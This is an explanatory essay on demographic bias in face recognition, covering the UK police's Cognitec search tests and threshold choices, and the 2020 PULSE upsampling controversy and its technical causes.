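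Large ratios have persisted as programs have improved. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a finding reported by the Federation of American Scientists about the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. NIST uses groups like these, but the comparison combines differences in region, sex and age, so it overstates the difference between races alone. It also omits the underlying rates, and the same ratio can have very different practical consequences. If the system falsely matched the men once in ten million comparisons, it would falsely match the women about once in 28,000. If the rate for the men were once in 100,000, the rate for the women would be about once in 280.

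### The British police database

The best programs protect people only if the authorities buy them. Grother and colleagues wrote that a system's owner has a duty to "know their algorithm", ideally by testing it on the pictures it will process in use. British police use a program from the German company Cognitec to search custody photographs, and the Home Office upgraded it in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, the department's own tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's independent test in the winter of 2023.

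The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 photographs for pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly recruited through agencies for actors and extras. The table converts the results to rates per 10,000 searches. False matches come from searches for people who were not in the database, and missed matches from searches for people who were.

| Match threshold | False matches: white people | False matches: Asian people | False matches: Black people | False matches: Black women | Missed matches: everyone |
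|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 260 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 810 |

Comparing groups only by the ratio of their false match rates can mislead. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people gave a false match about 140 times as often as searches for white people, but at 0.70 only about four times as often. The lower threshold looks fairer by that ratio, although it gives nine times as many false matches for Black people as 0.80 does. The National Physical Laboratory also notes that, in general, applying a threshold increases the relative imbalance between groups but reduces false positives for every group.

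The figure for Black people also combines very different rates for men and women. At 0.80, searches for Black men gave 40 false matches per 10,000, compared with 990 for Black women. A headline about "Black people" is accurate as an average, but most of the errors came from searches for women. Rates also differed by age, at 520 per 10,000 for people aged 21 to 29 and about 10 for those over 41.

Some of these numbers are imprecise. The rate for Black women is based on photographs of 60 volunteers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 470 to 1,510 per 10,000. The rate for white people comes from roughly one mistaken search out of about 1,600, so a second mistake would have halved the ratio of 140, though chance cannot explain the gap itself.

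### Why a false match is not a wrongful arrest

A rate of 990 per 10,000 means that about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned at least one wrong face. It is not an arrest rate, because a trained operator and an investigator are supposed to review the faces and look for other evidence first, and the laboratory did not test those steps. The rate also excludes searches for people who are in the database, and the published results do not show how many of the roughly 25,000 searches a month are of each kind.

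Real searches differ from the test in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. The police database holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, which creates more chances for a false match. Police also search with stills from security cameras and phones, while the volunteers' pictures were generally sharp and well posed. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality and that operators may need to adjust the threshold in response.

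There is little evidence of actual harm. According to police chiefs' documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. The journalists noted that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. They also wrote that "thousands of suspects could have been misidentified", given that forces had made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. It is plausible that the program suggested thousands of wrong faces, but this is not evidence that police investigated thousands of innocent people.

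The lack of reported arrests is not very reassuring either, because the records are poor. CaraComp lists missing records among the police inspectorate's findings of November 2026 and points out that someone could become a suspect with no record of why. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors did find a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a result and taken "inappropriate investigative action".

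### The stricter setting that police abandoned

The Home Office summary's sentence about the problem begins "At the operational setting used by police", though its phrase "in a limited set of circumstances" suggests that the problem arose only under unusual conditions. The department and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was, but the summary states that at this setting the program finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the program found only 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 91.9% at 0.90. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap was large.

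The phrase could instead refer to searches for people who are not in the database, because those searches produce most false positives. Such searches are probably common. Before police chiefs tightened the setting in 2024, 44% of searches returned no possible match. Some of those must have used poor pictures of people who were in the database, but probably not all of them did.

The police chiefs dropped the stricter setting after a month. They wrote in their documents that it "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

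The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, far more than the laboratory's results can explain. If police moved from 0.80 to 0.90, the results on the volunteers' photographs suggest they would lose only about 7 in 100 correct matches, so the share should have dropped to about 51%. Blurred stills may score so much lower than good photographs that the stricter setting removed a great many correct matches. If so, the forces had a serious reason to complain. Another possibility is that most of the possible matches at the looser setting were wrong, which is conceivable in a database of 19 million photographs, and that the forces lost little except false leads. Police could find out by checking a sample of the lost matches against the results of the investigations.

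Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He is clearly right if the stricter setting mostly removed false leads, but more than convenience was at stake if it removed many correct ones, because some victims' attackers would have gone unidentified.

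### The regulators' complaint

Several public bodies were angry about the secrecy as well as the errors. A parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* shows that Home Office ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, received the final report in April 2025 and had an updated version for publication that October. The department published it on 4 December 2025, 14 months after ministers first learned of the bias.

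The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Keaney also referred to "historical bias", although police were still using the program. Preston and colleagues, speaking for the local police commissioners, wrote that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework" and complained that officials had not told the affected communities or leading organisations in the field about the known failures.

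The government had also left one of the main oversight posts empty. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the role of biometrics commissioner had been vacant for almost a year before William Webster took it up on 1 November 2025, and that the related role of surveillance camera commissioner had been vacant even longer. Webster responded to the Home Office's disclosure by calling for the "timely publication of relevant research".

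The government said in the parliamentary answer that the early findings were a draft, which officials explored with the laboratory and discussed with policing experts. That is a fair reason not to publish in October 2024, but it does not explain why ministers held the final report for eight months, or why nobody told the data regulator even though police chiefs had considered the draft reliable enough to change the threshold. The complaint about this secrecy would stand even if the program had never harmed anyone, so accuracy figures cannot resolve it.

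### The position in November 2026

The Home Office published the laboratory's report alongside a public consultation on police use of facial recognition. It formally replied to the consultation on 4 November 2026 in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Its announcement that day, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), opened with the statement that facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. The announcement also promised "tough new safeguards" and an independent watchdog to oversee current and future technologies. These were still plans for legislation, and police continued to operate under existing law.

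The inspectorate, which the Home Office had asked to look into the matter, reported about a week later. According to Bot Mutiny, it found that some investigators mistook leads for evidence, that users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. It concluded that there was "no comprehensive statutory framework" for the technology, which made it harder for forces to know what the law allowed. The Inspector of Constabulary, Kathryn Stone, called for clearer law and stronger national standards.

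The two sides again drew opposite conclusions from the same official document. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said it was "alarming" that officers treated matches as evidence. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

CaraComp also reports inspectorate figures showing that UK police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,300 searches a month, close to the Home Office's estimate of 25,000 for the national database. If most of the searches used that database, police were almost certainly not using the strict 2024 setting, at which only 14% of searches returned a possible match. The 74% figure does not show how many of the matches were correct.

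The Home Office proposes to remedy the bias with a new program from the French company Idemia, which it intends to use in a new national facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested the program on the same volunteers. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that over a wide range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the program found every person who was in the database and gave no false matches.

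A perfect score leaves no errors to compare between groups, so the results outside that range are more informative about bias. When the scientists loosened the threshold until 5% of searches for absent people gave a false match, they found statistically significant differences by age but not by ethnicity. This is good evidence that the new program has a much smaller racial gap in false positives than the old one, and supports ITIF's argument that buyers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a better program. At a very strict threshold, however, the new program missed more Black people than white or Asian people, and it found 90.2% of Black women compared with 95.3% of Black men.

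The test does not guarantee equally good results in police use. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the test could easily have missed a false match rate of a few in a thousand among them. It also used better photographs and a far smaller database than real investigations do. The Home Office planned to begin operational testing in early 2026 and expected the program to enter service that year. But the inspectors still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were using the old program during the inspection. It is unclear whether they have switched since.

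### What a test can settle, and what it cannot

A good test can measure how often a program makes each kind of error on a given set of photographs at a given threshold. The laboratory's results disprove the claim that the old police program treated all groups alike at a threshold of 0.80, and NIST's disprove the claim that every face recognition program has a large racial gap. Better tests could also answer some open questions, such as how the programs perform on security camera stills and how many wrong matches police operators catch.

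People who accept the test figures can still disagree about where to set the threshold for a match. Consider a hypothetical 10,000 searches in which half the people searched for are in the database and error rates are like those for the laboratory's volunteers. Raising the old program's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 80 correct matches and prevent 125 false ones. Raising it again to 0.90 would lose another 275 correct matches and prevent only 10 more false ones. Somebody has to decide how many missed suspects to accept to prevent one false match, and the answer depends on how serious the crimes are and what police do with a match. The two errors also affect different people, since a missed match may leave a victim without justice and a false match affects someone whose old custody photograph is still in the database.

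The official judgment of whether a system is fair also involves a choice of this kind. Under the National Physical Laboratory's rules, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, searches for Black women gave 120 false matches per 10,000 and searches for white people gave none, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to assess as significant. With several thousand volunteers instead of 401, the same rates would probably have counted as a significant difference. The rule keeps a system from being judged unfair because of a chance result, but it sometimes passes a system with a real gap.

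McLaughlin and Castro complained that many critics refuse to say what accuracy would satisfy them, and inferred that those critics oppose the technology for other reasons and do not seriously want it improved. Asking for a number is reasonable when a critic objects only to inaccuracy. But some critics, including the ACLU, had said openly that they opposed police surveillance even with an accurate program, so they had no reason to name an acceptable error rate. ITIF itself wanted government to set accuracy standards and operators to choose their thresholds carefully. In the British case, the Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the threshold, so the public could not tell how many false matches officials had decided to accept.

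## What happened in the 2020 dispute over the face-upsampling program PULSE?

PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University published in March 2020, turns a pixelated portrait into a sharp one, a task called upsampling. The Verge (2020), in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)*, explained that the program searches the imaginary faces that another program, NVIDIA's StyleGAN, can generate. It looks for one that would match the input if pixelated, and does not restore the original picture. Many different faces would match, so the task has no single right answer, and testers cannot count errors as they count false matches in a database search. PULSE tended to pick white faces, and people argued about why for more than a week.

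The programmer Denis Malimonov posted a public demo called Face Depixelizer on Twitter on 19 June. The next day a user named Chicken3gg posted a pixelated but recognisable portrait of Barack Obama beside the white man's face that the program had made from it. The machine learning engineer Robert Osazuwa Ness ran the code on pictures of himself and of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and also got white-looking faces. He told Vice that the problem was well known, and that the Obama picture was a "much more poignant example" because viewers could recognise him in the blurred image.

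Less than four weeks earlier, on 25 May, a white police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and people around the world were still protesting. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had just halted or ended sales of facial recognition to police. Advertisers were preparing to boycott Facebook over hateful content. There was also evidence that few Black people worked in AI research. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, had counted six Black people among the 8,500 attendees at the field's leading conference in 2016, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). VentureBeat cited a 2019 analysis that found no Black employees at Facebook's AI research lab.

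### One sentence, three readings

Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, wrote that the Obama image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI". On 21 June Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because its network was trained on mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

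His opening sentence can mean that skewed data is one cause of bias, the main cause or the only cause. Taken literally, it makes only the first claim, since it leaves open what happens when the data is not biased. The rest of the post was only about PULSE, and the program's developers gave a similar explanation. They wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", though there could be other factors.

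Gebru, who by then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, answered the same day. "I'm sick of this framing. Tired of it," she wrote, adding, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She had taken LeCun to mean that data was the only cause. He had not written that, but she had reason to read him that way. LeCun and other prominent researchers had made the same point several times before, according to *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the dispute. Gebru had also just given a tutorial at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in which she complained that many people's understanding went no further than asking for more diverse datasets.

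Gebru was also talking about harms, while LeCun was explaining a program's output. A system can do harm even if its data is flawless. Andrew Ng, in *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter to readers prompted by the exchange, gave the example of a program that sets interest rates for payday loans. In California a lender can charge 459% on a two-week loan of $100, and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately. A program that treated every borrower alike would still hurt them more than others. So Gebru could be right that better data would leave many harms in place, even if LeCun was right about why PULSE drew white faces.

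Much of Gebru's reply was about who should be doing the explaining. "Listen to us," she wrote. She told LeCun to watch the tutorial she had given with Emily Denton and to learn from Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who had spoken that spring at ICLR, a conference of which LeCun was president. Gebru appealed both to scholarship and to the experience of "people from marginalized communities". Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, read her comments as an example of what the sociologist Robert Merton called the insider doctrine, the view that members of a group have privileged or even exclusive access to knowledge about it. That reading fits her appeal to experience better than her appeal to scholarship, because telling someone to watch a tutorial assumes that an outsider can learn from it.

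Besides the technical dispute, Gebru objected that people like LeCun did not listen. Even during worldwide protests, she wrote, people "assume they're experts in everything" and do not try to learn.

The case for Gebru is that she was publicly correcting a leading figure, whose words many people would repeat, on her own specialty. She could hardly be accused of neglecting data, since she had proposed a scheme for documenting datasets. CVPR's organisers called her tutorial "required viewing for us all". The case for LeCun is that he had given a short, plausible explanation of one program's fault and was rebuked for a general claim he had not made.

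### Researchers or engineers?

A separate dispute started the same day over whether researchers needed to choose their data more carefully. LeCun wrote that the people who needed to do so were "not so much ML researchers but ML engineers", because bias has much worse consequences "in a deployed product than in an academic paper".

This is hard to dispute as a ranking of dangers, since a biased police search, unlike a biased picture in a journal, can lead to an arrest. But many readers took it as excusing researchers. Kurenkov (2020) collected their replies in The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*. Birna van Riemsdijk saw it as another version of the "I'm just the engineer" attitude and cited a professional code of ethics that applies to everyone in computing. Michael Rovatsos pointed out that when scientists found that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, they did not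 leave the problem to refrigerator manufacturers. Alex Polozov told LeCun that "you may be right but that's beside the point", since researchers release models that others build into products as they see fit.

Deborah Raji, whose audits had followed up Gender Shades, made the argument most directly. She told The Verge that LeCun ran an industrial laboratory that regularly tried to turn research into products, and that she could not understand how someone in that position failed to acknowledge that research sets norms for engineers. LeCun replied that he had "absolutely never, ever said or even hinted" that it does not. He was right about his wording, since "not so much" is a comparison, but his remark contained no guidance on what researchers should do differently.

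Others thought the remark uncontroversial. One Twitter user argued that researchers have to use the standard datasets, even biased ones, to compare new work with old, and that they are not responsible for every later use as long as they disclose the bias. A commenter on Reddit added that collecting data is expensive and proposed warning labels for models trained on unrepresentative samples. Someone else listed steps that cost no money, such as giving more weight to under-represented groups in training, and measuring and reporting any remaining bias. Fabian Offert questioned the use of faces at all, because Duke's press release had suggested that the method could sharpen medical and satellite images.

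PULSE's history supports the critics on this point. Sachit Menon and Alex Damian, two of its developers, were undergraduates when they did the work. They told The Register (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020) that they had overlooked the bias because they tested the program on CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs in which about 90% of the faces are white. Three months after they published, Malimonov's demo made their method available to the public without a company's engineers first checking it for faults. LeCun's ranking still holds, because a program that generates imaginary people cannot do the kind of damage that a false match in a police database can.

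### Seventeen posts on 22 June

LeCun answered Gebru the next day in a thread of 17 posts. He wrote that if he had meant to blame data alone, he would have said that systems are biased "*only* when data is biased". He said he was talking about PULSE specifically, where the bias "clearly comes from the data". He then listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve) and how people deploy it.

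This conceded most of Gebru's technical point, but LeCun also argued that day that modern networks learn their own features, which "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias". Maxim Raginsky called that "a bold assertion that needs proof". Gebru had taken the first post as a stronger claim than it was, but she was not wrong to suspect that it reflected a general view. LeCun thought data was the main cause of bias in most modern systems, and several specialists disagreed.

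Many readers took LeCun's clarification as a lecture. Gebru, an expert on bias, had asked him to listen, and he had replied by explaining the causes of bias to her. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called it a "17-tweet lecture which asked her not one question". Devin Guillory, a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected that LeCun had neither refuted Gebru's points nor asked her to clarify them. Some called it mansplaining, a man's condescending explanation to a woman, often of something she knows better than he does. LeCun said the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but for readers who knew much less than she did. Ana Marasović answered that this was not obvious at all, because he had posted it as a reply to someone saying "listen to us". Since a public reply on Twitter is addressed to one person but read by many, an explanation that is useful to other readers can still patronise the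 person it answers.

LeCun ended the thread by writing that "people like us" should discuss these questions in a "non-emotional and rational manner", and that assuming bad intent only inflames emotions, hurts people who could help and delays solutions. Many read these otherwise ordinary rules for debate as a rebuke because they came at the end of a reply to Gebru's angry posts. Vallor took him to be telling "a Black woman scholar, to fix her tone". Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, called it tone policing, which means criticising the manner of a complaint instead of answering it, and linked it to stereotypes about Black women. VentureBeat reported that LeCun had suggested Gebru avoid getting emotional. He had not named her in that sentence, and "people like us" includes himself, but he was replying to her.

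The charge of tone policing against LeCun is only partly fair. He had answered Gebru's technical claim at length before he mentioned emotion, but he had not answered her complaint that people in his position ignore the scholars who study these problems.

Gebru then withdrew. "Maybe your colleagues will try to educate you," she wrote. "Maybe not. But I have better things to do than this." LeCun said he was sad that she was "not willing to discuss the substance" and that he had hoped to learn something. He had just written 17 posts on the causes of bias, so his disappointment was understandable. Gebru also had reason to stop, because she had already directed him to a recorded tutorial and other scholars' work, and he had responded by explaining her own subject to her. They also disagreed about what the substance was, since Gebru thought it included who gets heard.

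### The third parties

Zajko (2020) writes in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that hundreds of people joined in over the following days. He adds that the criticism of LeCun was sharper because researchers had already had similar arguments many times.

Guillory made one of the harshest accusations, that LeCun was "gaslighting Black women and dismissing tons of scholarly work". Gaslighting means manipulating people until they doubt their own sanity, and nothing in LeCun's quoted posts comes close to that. The complaint about scholarship is better supported, since VentureBeat observed that LeCun never appeared to engage with Gebru's research during the exchange.

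Kareem Carr, another participant, thought the technical argument was "dumb" because better data and better algorithms would both help. He also wrote that people commonly retreat to technical details when they hear that a culture they care about is racist. LeCun's posts cannot confirm this theory about motives, because an engineer asked about a faulty program might talk about its training data simply because he thinks the fault lies there.

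LeCun's defenders mostly argued about conduct. David van Niekerk said that accusing someone of mansplaining over a "constructive and polite comment" only divides people. Another user told LeCun that people were understandably angry and that he had been "caught in the crossfire" while arguing in good faith. Others called his critics a mob.

The clearest disagreement about how to respond to criticism was between Le Roux and an anonymous user. Le Roux told LeCun "I know you mean well" and advised him to resist the urge to defend or explain himself, even if the criticism was unfounded. The anonymous user replied that this "isn't how reasoned debate works" and worried that the social justice movement's norms were making people unable to debate ideas. Le Roux's advice makes sense as a way to hear a critic out before answering. But as a permanent rule it would leave unfounded criticism unanswered,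 and in a technical dispute somebody eventually has to say which claims are false.

### An apology and a farewell

On Thursday 25 June LeCun endorsed the anonymous user's view in a Facebook post. Later that day he wrote to Gebru on Twitter that he admired her work and was "sorry that the way I communicated here became the story". He also said he wished she would talk with him and others at Facebook about how to fight bias together. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, apologised for how the conversation had escalated and said it was important to listen to people who had experienced racial injustice.

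Gebru did not accept LeCun's apology. She compared it to being told "I'm sorry that's how it made you feel", and wrote that attention had turned to his manner "because its a pattern of marginalization". LeCun had said he regretted that his communication drew so much attention, but not what was wrong with it. On the same day, he had also promoted the opinion that his critics' norms endangered debate. Still, he had publicly praised her and proposed working together, which was a real change from the thread of 22 June.

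LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter on Sunday 28 June. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* quotes his farewell, in which he asked everyone to stop attacking each other, and especially to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics. He thought he had broken "the linguistic codes of modern social justice". He was back by the following March, when The Next Web (2021) shows him arguing with a journalist on Twitter. By then, Gebru had left Google after a separate dispute.

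Kurenkov reproduced the text of most of the important posts up to 24 June, but the record of the last days is thinner. Synced's article quotes the apology, Gebru's answer to it and the farewell, as well as an earlier post in which Gebru called LeCun's view of researchers and engineers "UNBELIEVABLE". VentureBeat paraphrases Pesenti's apology and LeCun's Facebook post, though Kurenkov also records that LeCun endorsed the anonymous user's view. VentureBeat also paraphrases Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, as urging people to recognise that bias goes beyond data. Analytics India Magazine's *Machines Are Indifferent, We Are Not* links to a post by Dean but does not give its text. VentureBeat's article was openly critical of LeCun, and much of the quarrel was about wording, so its paraphrases are weak evidence of how he or anyone else sounded.

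### Kurenkov's analysis

Kurenkov, a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford and an editor of The Gradient, drew six lessons from the dispute. He said he wanted readers who were uncomfortable with the criticism of LeCun to try to understand it. He thought "mansplaining" and "tone policing" were accurate descriptions, but left both terms out of his personal assessment because he expected them to put some readers off. He also said that he had immense respect for both researchers and did not attribute bad intent to LeCun.

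Kurenkov thought LeCun's first post had several reasonable readings, and that Gebru had corrected a common and harmful one. He found LeCun's reply that he was "absolutely *not*" making that reduction defensive and rather hostile, because it dismissed her criticism without admitting that LeCun's wording had invited it. He thought the closing appeal for calm implied that LeCun had been perfectly reasonable and that Gebru was being irrational. Kurenkov suggested a shorter answer: "It was not my intent to suggest that, thank you for pointing this out."

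LeCun could have given that answer without conceding anything on the technical question, since he did deny that data was the only cause. It would probably have been better received than 17 posts. But it would not have resolved the real disagreement, because LeCun still believed that data was the main cause in most systems and would have had to argue for that at some point.

Kurenkov examines Gebru's conduct less closely. He describes her first reply as exasperated and explains why, but does not consider whether she could have asked LeCun which meaning he intended. If she had, LeCun might have given the list of five causes a day earlier, with less anger on both sides. Kurenkov would presumably answer that specialists had corrected this misconception too often to owe anyone another patient question, and that a leader in the field has a greater duty to be careful because his words reach so many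 people. The second point is persuasive about LeCun's first post but less so about the replies, because Gebru was also a prominent researcher with a large audience.

He had more praise for PULSE's developers. Menon, Damian and colleagues added a section on the bias to their paper, *PULSE* (2020), with possible causes and success rates for different groups. They also attached a model card, a standard format that Gebru had helped devise for summarizing a program's intended uses and limits. "We don't want to point fingers at anyone," Menon and Damian told The Register. Menon, who is Indian, said the program often made him white when they tried it on his photograph.

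## Was the cause of PULSE's white faces the data or the method?

LeCun had attributed PULSE's white faces to its training data, and Gebru had objected to explanations that consider only data. According to The Verge, the artist Mario Klingemann blamed the way PULSE searches for a face. In later experiments, the mostly white training data largely determined which race PULSE favoured, and the search method made the results more lopsided than the data.

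### How PULSE finds a face

PULSE relies on StyleGAN, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of an imaginary face. Changing the numbers changes the face. PULSE starts with a random list, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the blurry input and compares the two. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. If *G*(*z*) is the face that StyleGAN makes from the numbers *z*, PULSE looks for a *z* such that

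‖shrunken *G*(*z*) − input‖ ≤ *ε*

where the left side measures the difference between the two small pictures and *ε* is a small tolerance. PULSE also keeps *z* on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. Nearly all the random lists that StyleGAN normally starts from lie close to such a surface, and lists from elsewhere may not give realistic faces.

Many different faces can match the same low-resolution picture. At the largest enlargement in *PULSE*, from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, the program replaces each pixel with 4,096 new ones, which can be arranged in many ways that average to the same colour. A brown patch could be dark skin in bright light or paler skin in shadow. Klingemann told The Verge that there were "probably millions of possible faces" for one pixelated picture, all equally correct. Older programs tended to produce roughly the average of the matching faces, which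 looks blurred. PULSE produces one sharp face, so it has to invent details that the input lacks, including some that people use to judge race.

The test does not measure race, so a white man's face can count as a successful match for a picture of Obama. The developers originally ran PULSE on celebrity photographs, and it never failed this test. They later warned in their model card that the test does not show how varied the faces are. They also wrote that they intended the face version "purely as an art project" and that it was not suitable for identifying people.

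### Four possible causes

After the Obama picture spread, the developers considered four explanations. One was that PULSE searched only the surface of a sphere in StyleGAN's latent space, so it would miss non-white faces if they were concentrated elsewhere. They tried spheres of other sizes and saw no effect.

StyleGAN might also have contained too few faces matching people of colour. The first public version of the code returned a picture even when the search had failed, so some of the white faces might have been failures. To check, the developers took 100 photographs per group from FairFace, a racially balanced collection, and ran PULSE five times on each photograph. It found a fitting face 79.2% of the time for Black people, 83.4% for white people and between 87.0% and 90.2% for the other five racial groups. White people had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches do not explain why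 PULSE favoured white faces.

On 1 July 2020 the newsletter The Batch misreported these percentages. It wrote in *Image Resolution in Black and White* that the developers had trained PULSE on a more diverse dataset and that its "accuracy with respect to race" then ranged from 79% to 90%. The developers had used FairFace only for testing, and had counted how often PULSE found any fitting face, of whatever race, so a white face for a Black person counted as a success. Readers of The Batch could easily have concluded that better data had already largely solved the problem, but nobody had shown this.

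The developers also asked whether the search was overlooking suitable faces. If it was, starting from enough random points should have found some, but they tried this and again saw no effect. Klingemann, however, used the same StyleGAN model with his own search method and reported that starting from different random points produced more non-white faces from the pixelated Obama picture.

It is hard to say who was right, because the developers published no figures for this test and Klingemann posted only a few pictures. He was not sure his method was an improvement, and Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, a blog post from the same week, called his results "marginally better". Still, his pictures suggest that StyleGAN could produce plausible non-white faces that PULSE usually missed.

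The developers thought StyleGAN itself was the most likely source of the white faces. They cited an analysis by Joni Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. Other researchers had found more diverse faces by giving StyleGAN numbers far outside its normal range, but this could also make it produce cats. When the developers loosened their own limits further, they mostly got unrealistic faces or pictures that were not faces.

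Zentralwerkstatt also reported that the researchers Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White suspected mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator leaves out part of the variety in its training data. Later evidence counts against this as an explanation of StyleGAN's racial mix. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues had paid workers label 1,000 photographs from StyleGAN's training collection, and the workers judged 69% of the people white and 4% Black. The team, which included LeCun's critic Devin Guillory, then trained a newer version of StyleGAN on sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the faces were Black and the rest white. Each time, the generated faces matched the training mix to within the margin of error.

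StyleGAN drew mostly white faces because its training photographs showed mostly white people. But this does not fully explain why PULSE gave Obama a white face. A generator that draws a Black face one time in ten can draw one, and the pixelated portrait contained enough information for people to recognise him.

### How a majority can take over completely

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explained how a method can turn a moderate skew into a total one. Suppose that a program redraws blurry pictures of pets, and that 80% of the pets are dogs. The pictures are so poor that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. For that picture, the weight in favour of a dog is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the weight in favour of a cat is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The probability that it shows a dog is therefore

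0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3.

All the other pictures are weaker evidence of a cat, so the probability of a dog is always at least two in three. A program built to be right as often as possible will therefore draw a dog every time, getting 80% of the pets right but every cat wrong.

This result requires both the skewed population and the rule for choosing. If half the pets were cats, the same catlike picture would have a 2/3 chance of showing a cat, so the program would draw one. If 80% were dogs but the program used a different rule, it could draw some cats.

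PULSE does not calculate these probabilities but stops at whatever fitting picture its search reaches, so the example alone proves nothing about it. Jalal and colleagues therefore tested PULSE and an alternative method, posterior sampling, on real photographs of cats and dogs. They trained generators on different mixtures of the two, shrank test photographs to a few pixels, and used a classifier to count how many animals changed species when each method redrew them. The table gives the share of animals each method turned into the other species from 8 × 8 pixel inputs. The test photographs had the same mixture of cats and dogs as the training data.

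| Training data | PULSE: cats | PULSE: dogs | Sampling: cats | Sampling: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | 81% | 2% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | 32% | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | 0.2% | 98% | 14% | 75% |

When most of the training images were of dogs, PULSE turned most cats into dogs and hardly any dogs into cats. When most were of cats, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog. When the numbers were equal, it made mistakes about equally often on both. The search method was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the training data determined which group PULSE favoured.

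The method also mattered. When 80% of the training images were of dogs, PULSE turned cats into dogs about 40 times as often as it turned dogs into cats, whereas with posterior sampling the ratio was about five. PULSE was sometimes biased even when its generator had learned from equal numbers of cats and dogs. When the researchers shrank each photograph to a single pixel, which contains almost no information about species, PULSE got 64% of the cats and 37% of the dogs wrong.

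### Sampling, and two ideas of fairness

Posterior sampling means choosing an answer at random in proportion to its probability. If a blurry picture has a 2/3 chance of showing a dog and a 1/3 chance of showing a cat, the program produces a dog two times in three and a cat one time in three. Jalal and colleagues did this by changing the picture in small steps to make it more probable and adding random noise at each step, so that in the long run each kind of picture appears about as often as its probability implies. A user who gets an unsuitable face can run the program again or compare several results.

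Because it is random, posterior sampling made more mistakes than PULSE when 80% of the animals were dogs, getting 129 of the 625 wrong rather than 111. It made a similar number of mistakes in each direction, turning 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. But there were four times as many dogs, so 56% of the cats changed species and only 12% of the dogs did.

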